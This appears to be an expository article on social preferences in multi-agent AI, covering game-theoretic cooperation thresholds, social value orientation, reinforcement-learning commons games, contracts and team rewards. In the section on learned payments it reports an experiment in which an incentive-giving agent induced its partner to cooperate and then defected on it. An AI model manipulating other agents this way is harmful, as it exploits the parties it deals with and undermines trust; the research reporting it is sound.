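# Social preferences in multi-agent AI: self-interest, altruism, fairness and reputation in game models

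## How concern for others enters a game

An artificial agent has social preferences when its choices depend on what other agents receive or how they behave. The subject comes up wherever several agents share a resource, bargain or work on a common task. For example, two software agents sharing a pool of computing time can each take as much as possible or leave some for the other. Designers influence which of these happens when they decide what each agent maximises. They may give an agent no concern for others, a fixed concern for what others gain, a dislike of unequal outcomes, or a concern that varies with how the others have behaved. Most of the tools for describing these options come from economics and social psychology, where researchers developed them to explain why people so often cooperate when narrow self-interest would lead them not to.

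An agent's payoff is what the game gives it, such as money, points or apples. Its utility is what it maximises, which may be the payoff alone or the payoff modified by some concern for others. Here, individualism and collectivism refer to designs for agents, not traits of cultures. An individualist agent's utility is its own payoff, while a collectivist agent maximises the group's payoff or chooses as a member of the group.

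### Greed and fear

The simplest setting is a matrix game, in which two players each pick one of two actions at the same time and a table lists what each gets for every combination. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one, although the players may have to randomise between actions to reach it. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"), with T > R > P > S. Defecting yields more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get P, though both would prefer R. Games like this, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if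 all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two reasons to defect, greed and fear, which Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, measures as differences between payoffs. Greed is T − R, the extra that a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss that a player avoids by defecting on a defector. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a wider definition of the social dilemma that requires greed or fear but not necessarily both. It therefore includes Chicken, where the only reason to defect is greed, and the Stag Hunt, where the only reason is fear. A moderate concern for others can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into either of these games.

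### The effective matrix

In social psychology, Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory describes what happens when a player cares about more than its own payoff. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) summarises the theory, which starts from the "given matrix", the table of payoffs set by the situation. Each player re-evaluates every cell according to its own orientation towards the other, producing an "effective matrix". According to the theory, the effective matrix predicts behaviour better than the given matrix does.

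Van Lange and colleagues list several ways to make this transformation. A cooperative player adds the two payoffs, an altruistic player counts only the other's, and a competitive player subtracts the other's payoff from its own. An aggressive player wants the other's payoff to be low. These preferences are all weighted sums of the two payoffs, with different weights. A preference for equality does not fit this form, because a player who wants equal outcomes wants the other to gain when the other is behind and to lose when the other is ahead. Designers who want such an agent penalize the gap between the payoffs, which is known as inequity aversion.

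The transformation changes how a player evaluates an outcome but not the payoffs themselves. An altruist whose partner defects still receives S, which is a loss in points however highly the altruist values the outcome.

### Social value orientation

Watching a person or an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma is not enough to show how much weight it puts on others, because a player may defect out of selfishness or only because it expects the other to defect. In 1968 the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock devised the decomposed game to remove this ambiguity. One person alone decides how much goes to self and how much to another, so expectations about the other's move don't affect the choice. Suppose one option gives 100 to the chooser and 50 to the other, and the second gives 85 to each. Anyone who picks the second gives up 15 so that the other gains 35. If that person's utility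 is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, the weight on the other's payoff must be at least 15/35, or about 0.43, of the weight on their own.

Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, gave these choices a geometric form. Their model has a single parameter, the relative weight that a player gives to its own and the other's outcomes, and the earlier categories are particular values of it. One's own payoff runs along the horizontal axis, the other's along the vertical axis, and the available splits lie on a circle around the origin. A person's social value orientation (SVO) is the angle of the split they like best, measured from the horizontal axis. At 0 degrees only one's own payoff counts, at 45 degrees both count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other's does. A competitor, who wants to be ahead, is at −45 degrees. If utility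 is one's own payoff plus *a* times the other's, *a* is the tangent of the angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, later gave learning agents such an angle as a target.

The slider measure, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in 2011, is a practical way to estimate the angle. It has six main items. Each is a line of possible splits between two endpoints, and the respondent marks the split they like best. The six lines connect four points, one for each idealised type:

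| Type | To self | To other |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 50 | 100 |
| Prosocial | 85 | 85 |
| Individualistic | 100 | 50 |
| Competitive | 85 | 15 |

To score the answers, one subtracts 50 from the average amount for self and from the average amount for the other, then finds the angle whose tangent is the second result divided by the first. A score above 57.15 degrees counts as altruistic, one between 22.45 and 57.15 as prosocial, one between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. The boundaries are irregular because the six lines cover only part of the ring, so a perfect altruist scores 61.39 degrees rather than 90. Nine further items distinguish the wish to raise the joint total from the wish to make the two shares equal, which the main score mixes together.

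People get similar scores when they take the measure twice. In the designers' study, the correlation between two sessions a week apart was 0.92, against 0.60 for an older instrument based on the ring. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent test on 88 students, used a longer interval and also found that the slider had the highest retest reliability of the three measures it compared. It found too that the slider does not spread random answers evenly over the categories. This may be because marking the midpoint of all six lines gives a score of about 23 degrees, almost exactly on the border between individualistic and prosocial. A respondent with no preference will therefore tend to land in one of those two categories, and a score slightly above the border is weak evidence of concern for others.

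### Two thresholds for cooperation

A weight on the other's payoff does not translate directly into cooperation. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and let each agent's utility be its own payoff plus *a* times the other's. The effective matrix then looks like this for either agent:

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Utility | Utility at *a* = 1/2 |
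|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3*a* | 4.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5*a* | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *a* | 1.5 |

Against a defector, cooperating yields 5*a* and defecting yields 1 + *a*, so cooperation is the best reply once *a* reaches 1/4, an angle of 14 degrees. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3*a* and defecting yields 5, so *a* has to reach 2/3, or 34 degrees. Cooperating with a defector therefore takes less altruism in this game than cooperating with a cooperator.

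An agent needs less concern for the other player to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up less and the other player gains more. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 and gives the other player 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 and gives the other player 3. Hashidate derives the general rule that each threshold is the agent's loss divided by the other player's gain. The threshold is (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector and (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator, where P − S is called fear and T − R is called greed.

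If both agents have the same weight, both defect when it is below 1/4, as selfish agents would, and both cooperate when it is above 2/3. Between these values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what it expects from the other, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of Chicken. This game has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which both randomise. In the first two, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing, although they care about each other equally.

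In the middle regime, an agent can be classed as prosocial and still defect. An agent with a weight of 1/2 has an angle of about 27 degrees, well inside the slider's prosocial range. If it took the slider test and chose the end of each line that gave it the most utility, it would score 37 degrees, which is also prosocial. Yet it will defect on a partner that it expects to cooperate, because defecting gives it a utility of 5 and cooperating gives it 4.5. We should therefore not expect a strong link between orientation and behavior in a single game, and the human data do not show one. When the slider's designers had 100 people take the test and then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24.

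Changing the payoffs to T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 keeps the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but lowers greed from 2 to 1 and raises fear from 1 to 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3*a* and defecting yields 4, so a weight of 1/3 (18 degrees) is enough. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4*a* and defecting yields 2 + 2*a*, so cooperation requires a weight of 1, which means caring about the other as much as about oneself. Agents with weights between 1/3 and 1 want to match each other, so both cooperate if they expect cooperation and both defect if they expect defection. For these agents the game has become a Stag Hunt, and the result depends on their expectations as well as their altruism.

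Expecting the other agent to cooperate has opposite effects in the two games. In both, an agent with a weight of 1/2 is indifferent when it thinks the other has a two in three chance of cooperating. If it thinks the chance is lower, it cooperates only in the game where greed is larger, and if higher, only in the game where fear is larger. A designer who makes agents more trusting will therefore get more cooperation in the game where fear is larger and less in the other, without changing how much the agents care.

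All this assumes that each agent knows the other's weight, which is rarely realistic. Hashidate also studies agents that know only their own. One of his examples is the fear-dominated game above with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which changes no best reply. The weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and both agents know this. Two symmetric equilibria still exist. If each agent expects nobody to cooperate, only an agent with a weight of 1 would cooperate, so virtually nobody does. If each expects everybody to cooperate, a weight of 1/3 is enough, so everybody does. In this example the cooperative equilibrium is more robust, because even a small expected rate of cooperation leads to a larger actual rate. Agents that repeatedly revise their expectations based on what they see would therefore drift towards full cooperation.

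There is some evidence that people respond to payoffs as the thresholds predict. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of one. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent to 34, 51 and then 60 per cent. Over the same steps, the weight an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 2 to 1/5, while the weight it needs to cooperate with a defector stays at 1/5. These results fit the model but do not prove that altruism caused the increase, since a higher R also makes cooperation more attractive to someone who merely hopes for a good joint outcome.

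### Learning agents

In a matrix game, cooperation is one of the actions an agent can choose. Much of the research on artificial agents uses a richer setting, in which agents have to work out for themselves what cooperating would involve. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward, which corresponds to the payoff in a matrix game. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the sum of its future rewards, with distant rewards counting somewhat less than near ones. In a Markov game, several such agents share one world, and what happens next depends on the current state of that world and on the actions of all the agents. Each agent usually sees only the part of the world around it, and it must learn while the others are learning too.

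The designer gives an agent concern for others by adding an intrinsic reward, computed from what the other agents are getting, to the extrinsic reward that the environment supplies. The agent learns to maximise the sum of the two, and the learning algorithm can stay the same. McKee and colleagues point out that this parallels interdependence theory, with the extrinsic reward corresponding to the given matrix and the sum to the effective matrix.

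Two games recur in this research, both with five players on a two-dimensional grid. In the rules Hughes and colleagues describe, each apple an agent collects is worth 1. An agent can also fire a beam that subtracts 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from its own.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40 per cent of it. Apples appear more slowly as waste increases, and at that saturation point they stop appearing. Each episode begins in this state, so no agent can eat until one goes to the river and cleans. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and an agent at the river is not picking apples, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean.

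In Harvest, which has no river, apples grow back only near other unpicked apples. An empty spot with three or more apples within two squares has a 5 per cent chance of growing a new one at each time step. The chance falls to 2 per cent with two apples nearby, half a per cent with one, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents in Harvest therefore help the group by holding back, rather than by doing work at a loss to themselves as in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues use a variant called HarvestPatch, in which the patches are clearly separate and each survives as long as it has at least one apple left.

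In both games, selfish conduct benefits the agent immediately and harms the group later. A simple payoff table cannot show whether the games are social dilemmas in the strict sense, because cooperation and defection are long sequences of moves. To test this, Hughes and colleagues removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup and stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas in Harvest. They then compared what a cooperator and a defector earned for each number of other cooperators in the group. Fear exists if defectors earn more when few others cooperate, and greed exists if defectors earn more when many do. Both games qualified as social dilemmas.

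Selfish learners do badly in HarvestPatch and Cleanup. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 selfish agents, drawing five at a time to play. At first the agents fined one another so often that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, but not to cooperate. In HarvestPatch they could not reliably keep the patches alive, and in Cleanup the average group total ended at about −10, worse than if all five had stood still.

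### Measuring how a group does

A single learner has one obvious score, its total reward. A group has none, since a high total may hide the fact that one agent got nearly everything. Researchers therefore report several measures side by side. Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards and measures efficiency. Hughes and colleagues measure equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If agent *i* ends the episode with return R*ᵢ* and there are N agents, then

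Equality = 1 − (Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |R*ᵢ* − R*ⱼ*|) / (2N Σ*ᵢ* R*ᵢ*).

If five agents have 100 apples each, their equality score is 1. If one agent has all 500 apples, the score is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents with no negative returns. The formula breaks down when fines push the group's total to zero or below, as happens in Cleanup, so equality scores for failing groups may be unreliable.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily throughout scores about 500, while one that strips the field at an even rate over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Fines lower the collective return without reducing the number of apples, so Hughes and colleagues also count the apples that agents eat in Harvest and the squares of waste that they remove in Cleanup.

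## Keeping agents self-interested and changing the incentives

The selfish learners that did badly in Cleanup and HarvestPatch got no reward for cleaning the river or sparing the last apple. One response is to leave the learners as they are and change the rules. On this individualist view, each agent should maximise only its own payoff, and designers should arrange the game so that cooperating increases that payoff. Economists call such work mechanism design, and researchers on multi-agent systems have long recommended it for coordination problems, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020).

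### The case for self-interest

An agent often acts on someone's behalf. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of a person who shares banking credentials with an agent. That person would not want the agent to donate from the account, even to a good cause, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely. In their view, an agent should put its principal's interests first unless told otherwise, and should cooperate with other agents only when both sides gain. Separate payoffs are also simpler to measure. An agent's score records what it obtained for its own principal, so the agent does not have to observe or estimate what others receive, as it would if its utility included their payoffs.

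Individualists also doubt that prosocial behaviour will last. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting or training a language model to be prosocial works only if its user or provider chooses to do it, and competition may favour those who do not. The paper calls its own approach "morality-agnostic" because it seeks rules under which even a fully selfish agent would cooperate. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar doubt about giving every learner the group's total reward, a scheme that self-interested parties may refuse to adopt.

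A selfish agent also has no goodwill for others to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that values the other's payoff at more than 2/3 of its own cooperates whatever the other does. A selfish partner can then earn 5 in every round while the agent earns 0. A selfish agent exploited this way would stop cooperating after the first round, and that threat can be enough to keep its partner cooperating.

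### Repetition

Suppose two selfish agents play this game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. (If the game never ends but agents value each round δ times as much as the one before, the mathematics is the same and δ is a discount factor.) Each agent follows a grim-trigger strategy: it cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. If neither defects, each expects a total of

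3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At that value the agents play only two rounds on average. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The threat to always defect is credible because once one agent does so, the other can do no better than defect too.

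The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula, so the game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where fear is larger than greed, has the same threshold. Fear still matters to an agent that is unsure of its partner's strategy, because it loses P − S in the first round if the partner is a defector.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Constant defection by both also remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish agents but does not guarantee it.

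This helps explain the failures in Cleanup and Harvest. An episode of 1,000 steps leaves plenty of time for reward and punishment, but the learners have to discover a conditional strategy by trial and error. Cleaning alone is not worthwhile for an agent, so it learns to go back to the field. To punish shirkers, the agent would also have to know who had cleaned, which is hard with its limited view.

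Language models can read the rules and reason about them, which makes the search easier. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. They compared single games with several sets of rules. One of these was mediation, in which agents can delegate to a third party that plays for them according to a plan known in advance. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually displaced the others.

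| Rules | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition, δ = 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is good evidence for the individualist position. Pressure to earn more eliminated the little cooperation in the single game, but made cooperation nearly universal under the other rules. The averages before selection depended heavily on the model. Under mediation, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate.

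Repetition also works only if partners will meet again, or at least if an agent's reputation follows it from one partner to the next. Wyse and colleagues observe that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect.

### Side payments and contracts

Agents that will not interact again can still pay each other to cooperate. They have to commit to the payments before they play, because a selfish agent that has already benefited has no reason to pay voluntarily, and its partner can foresee this.

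*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds such a stage to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state of the game and what they do. If no other agent vetoes it, the environment makes the transfers automatically. Agents can still choose any action, and the transfers add up to zero.

Their treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma also applies to the game above. Suppose the contract requires an agent that defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2.5. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 2.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Each agent now does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both will sign, since they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

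Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when every agent sees the whole state and the available contracts are detailed enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by deviating at any point in the game. This result is stronger than the one for repetition because it rules out the bad equilibria. It requires a single proposer, which keeps the entire gain because it offers the others only just enough to make them sign. With two or more proposers, an agent may manoeuvre for a better bargaining position at the group's expense, and the total reward can fall short of the maximum.

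The experiments used groups of two, four and eight learners in simplified versions of Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, a contract could pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed, with the other agents splitting the payment. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple in a sparse area could owe the others up to 10. Standard reinforcement learning worked poorly in the larger groups, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to play well under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on random contracts first, then held their play fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. These agents earned more than separately trained selfish learners, and at least as much as a single controller trained to maximise the total. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was large enough for selfish learners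 to avoid getting in each other's way.

The designers knew that cleaning and restraint help the group, and they based the contracts on that knowledge. The agents did not work out for themselves which behavior to reward, so the designers supplied some of the knowledge that a socially concerned agent would need.

### Learned payments

Yang and colleagues let the agents discover what to pay for. Each of their agents has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which takes in what the agent sees and what the others do and sets a payment to each of them. Training repeats four steps:

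1. The agents play an episode.
2. Each updates its policy using its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. They play again with the new policies.
4. Each adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward from the game in that second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The order matters because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. An ordinary learner with an extra "give reward" action can learn to use it only from benefits that appear within the same episode, and there may be none.

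In the two-player Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary selfish learners either stayed where they were or went for the door, and their combined reward was negative. Agents that learned to give each other reward came close to the maximum of 9. In two small versions of Cleanup, one agent took over the cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and gave it reward in return. Their combined reward approached that of centrally trained agents. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

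Some of the claimed advantages of self-interest disappear when agents learn to give each other rewards as incentives. Without access to the other agents' internals, an agent has to observe or estimate their observations, actions and rewards to learn which incentives work, although self-interest was supposed to make information about others' payoffs unnecessary. An agent can also use incentives to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could give incentives with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent induced its partner to cooperate and then defected on it. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Recipients in this system cannot refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse.

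### Rewarding language models for contributing

Incentives can also apply to models that work on one task together. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, treat a group of language models as players in a public goods game. In the usual version of that game, players bear the cost of their own contributions and share the benefits equally, so each does best by contributing nothing. Here three models answer a question in turn, each seeing either the previous answer or all the earlier ones, and the last answer counts as the group's. The reward for agent *i* is

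(ρ/n)C + γ(c*ᵢ*/B)C − ℓ*ᵢ* − F

where C is the score of the final answer, n the number of agents, c*ᵢ* the score of the agent's own answer and ℓ*ᵢ* the cost of producing it, for instance in tokens. F is a penalty that applies only if C falls below a pass mark B. The constants ρ and γ set the size of the shared reward and of the bonus for contributing.

Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and F are large enough, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the group passes. Their conditions are demanding. One requires ρ/n to exceed the cost of an extra point of quality, even at the highest quality. In an ordinary public goods game where each point of effort adds one point to the total, this condition would remove the dilemma, because contributing would be worthwhile without any bonus.

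They tested three small models, SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and trained a policy for each agent to steer its model's output. When each model was given only the previous answer, the scheme raised accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 79 to 93 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three copies of Qwen improved from 71 to 78 per cent on MMLU and from 77 to 94 per cent on GSM8K.

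These gains are weaker evidence about incentives than they look. A single Qwen model given a few worked examples scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, so three copies without the scheme did much worse than one. Free-riding could cause such a drop, but so could poor coordination. The comparison also lacks a group trained only on the final score, which would have shown whether the special reward mattered or any training would have helped.

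### Enforcement and its costs

In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, nobody can break a contract, because the environment changes the rewards to enforce it. Outside a simulation, somebody has to establish what the parties agreed and make them keep to it. Wyse and colleagues study this in a board game where two language models must trade coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, a separate model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether each move falls under the agreement. Contracts the players negotiated themselves could produce better joint outcomes than ordinary trading, but the players had to rely on the separate model's interpretation.

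Rules meant to prevent cheating can leave honest agents worse off. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 language-model agents, each told to maximise its own utility. Every agent produced one good and needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the experimenters added 16 programmed cheats. With communication alone, the honest agents accumulated an average utility of 1,209. A mediator that guaranteed delivery raised this to 1,556, but contracts lowered it to 1,130 and a system of costly fines to 685.

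Contracts did badly here, although they did best in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, despite the penalty. The baseline was hard to beat, probably because the agents dealt with the same neighbours throughout and remembered their past behaviour, so it already had the benefits of repetition. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Their mediator, which performed best, also charged no fee, which overstates its advantage. Most comparisons of this kind leave out such costs, but *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) includes them by simulating a financial system where compensation uses up balance-sheet capacity.

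Some incentives can be temporary. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent rewards and penalizes other learners, and in some games the learners keep cooperating after the planner is switched off. This is likely in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without added incentives, but in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents would go back to defecting.

A deeper limit is that no contract covers everything. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and the best the group could do. Agents can close this gap if they also give weight to the group's welfare.

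### When a payment equals a preference

The contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives selfish agents the same incentives they would have if they cared about each other. The table compares a selfish agent under the contract with an agent that has no contract but cares about the other as much as about itself (*a* = 1).

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Payoff after contract | Utility at *a* = 1 |
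|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each number in the last column is twice the number to its left, and doubling all utilities doesn't change any agent's choice. The match holds for other weights too. If the agent with the larger payoff hands over a share *t* of the difference, each agent chooses as if it put a weight of *t*/(1 − *t*) on the other's payoff. A payment of 1 is a fifth of the difference and corresponds to a weight of 1/4, the threshold at which an altruist begins to cooperate with a defector. A payment of 2 corresponds to a weight of 2/3, the threshold at which an altruist begins to cooperate with a cooperator.

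Liang and colleagues' reward is just as hard to classify. It gives each model a share of the group's score, as a collectivist designer might. Whether the models count as self-interested depends on whether one treats that share as part of the game's payoff or as an added concern for the group.

Altruism and the contract differ in what the agents actually receive. An altruist that cooperates with a defector gets 0 points, whereas an agent with the contract gets 2.5. The contract protects the cooperator, but only if both parties have signed it and someone enforces it. An altruistic weight requires neither, and the agent keeps it in games for which nobody has written a contract.

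## Counting the group's payoff: altruism, team reward and Kantian choice

A company that runs a fleet of delivery robots wants the whole fleet to deliver as much as possible, even in situations that no contract covers, and gains nothing when one robot outdoes another. It therefore has good reason to design each robot to act for the group's benefit. Some collectivist designs do this by adding the other agents' payoffs to each agent's own. Others leave the agent's payoff unchanged but have it choose the action it would want every agent to take.

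### Mixing payoffs

The simplest way to add concern for others is a weighted average. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent with one partner the utility

(1 − *m*) × own payoff + *m* × partner's payoff

The agent is selfish at *m* = 0, counts both payoffs equally at *m* = 1/2 and ignores its own payoff at *m* = 1. The weight *a* from the earlier examples equals *m*/(1 − *m*), so *m* = 0.4 gives *a* = 2/3.

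In larger groups, it matters whether the designer adds the average or the sum of the others' payoffs to an agent's own. In a group of 100, an agent that adds the sum at full weight counts each of the 99 other payoffs as much as its own, so its own hardly affects its choices. If every agent weights all payoffs equally, they all maximise the same number, which researchers call a team reward.

Concern for others can raise an agent's own payoff, even if its partner is selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer show this for Stag Hunts. In their basic game, two agents that both hunt get 2 each, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does. An agent that hunts alone gets less, say −1. A selfish agent then hunts only if it believes the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 2/3. For an agent with *m* = 1/2, the threshold is only 1/3, because it also gives weight to the loss its partner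 would suffer by hunting alone.

The general result covers games with R > T ≥ P > S, where hunting counts as cooperating. An agent hunts if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least

[(P − S) − *m*(T − S)] / (R + P − S − T)

This threshold falls as *m* rises. The agents revise their expectations after each round, so if both start above their thresholds, both hunt, their expectations rise and they keep hunting. Lowering even one agent's threshold therefore widens the range of starting expectations that lead to hunting. The threshold reaches zero at a weight *a* of (P − S)/(T − P), the same weight an altruist needs to cooperate with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with that much concern always hunts, and its partner learns to hunt too. In the basic game T equals P, so only a completely selfless agent has a threshold of zero, and equal concern makes hunting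 more likely but does not guarantee it.

In simulations of this game, making one agent of a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. In groups of five, though, one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent played with all the others. It had a large effect at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the others played only with it. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determined everyone's benefit, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

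Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on small grids. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, but did little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent. During early random exploration, the chased agent usually ran into the stag before its partner arrived, so it learned to keep away. The method also needs a partner that is still learning, because if the partner will forage whatever the other agent does, the prosocial agent would do better to be selfish.

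### How much concern a game requires

One can also fix the game and ask how much its players need to care about the group's payoff. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) gives each agent its own payoff plus *w* times the group's total. The selfishness level of the game is the smallest *w* at which an outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium.

To calculate the selfishness level, one takes each deviation from the group's best outcome that would benefit the deviator, and divides the deviator's gain by the group's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2, while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. At this level, the agent adds twice the total to its own payoff. Since the total includes its own payoff, the agent counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice.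 The other's payoff therefore has 2/3 the weight of its own, which is the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator.

In the second game, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, defecting on a cooperator gains the defector 1 and lowers the group's total by 2, so the level is only 1/2, or a weight of 1/3. By this measure, the second game needs much less concern for the group than the first. But the measure tests only whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and in the second game mutual defection also remains one until the weight reaches 1. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard. It finds the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to the others, while cooperation is still best whatever the others do. That share is 60 per cent in the first game and 50 per cent in the second, so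 the second game is harder by this standard.

The effect of group size depends on how the benefits spread. In a public goods game that doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 1/2 for four players, rising towards 1 as the group grows. In a different game, where each cooperator loses 1 and gives 3 to every other player, the level falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/11 with five, because each extra member adds another beneficiary.

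For the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource, the level is infinite. When agents can take any amount, an agent that takes slightly more than the best amount gains something, while the group's total hardly changes. The ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit, so only equal weight removes the temptation. This matters less in practice, because a weight just below 1 can still bring the agents close to the best outcome.

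### Learning from a shared reward

A team reward makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every game, but it is hard to learn from. An agent that sees only the group's total cannot easily tell whether its own action or someone else's raised it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe one result, the "lazy agent". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned to do something useful, the other's experiments tend to get in its way and lower the shared reward, so the other learns to do nothing. This differs from free-riding because the idle agent would earn more if it learned to help.

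Sunehag and colleagues address this problem by training a network to split the estimated value of the team's position into a part for each agent. The problem also occurs among language models, where *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces it to how a common training method calculates its loss, the quantity that training minimises. The paper proposes rewarding each model according to its influence on the result, using a measure based on the Shapley value, which credits each member of a group with its average contribution.

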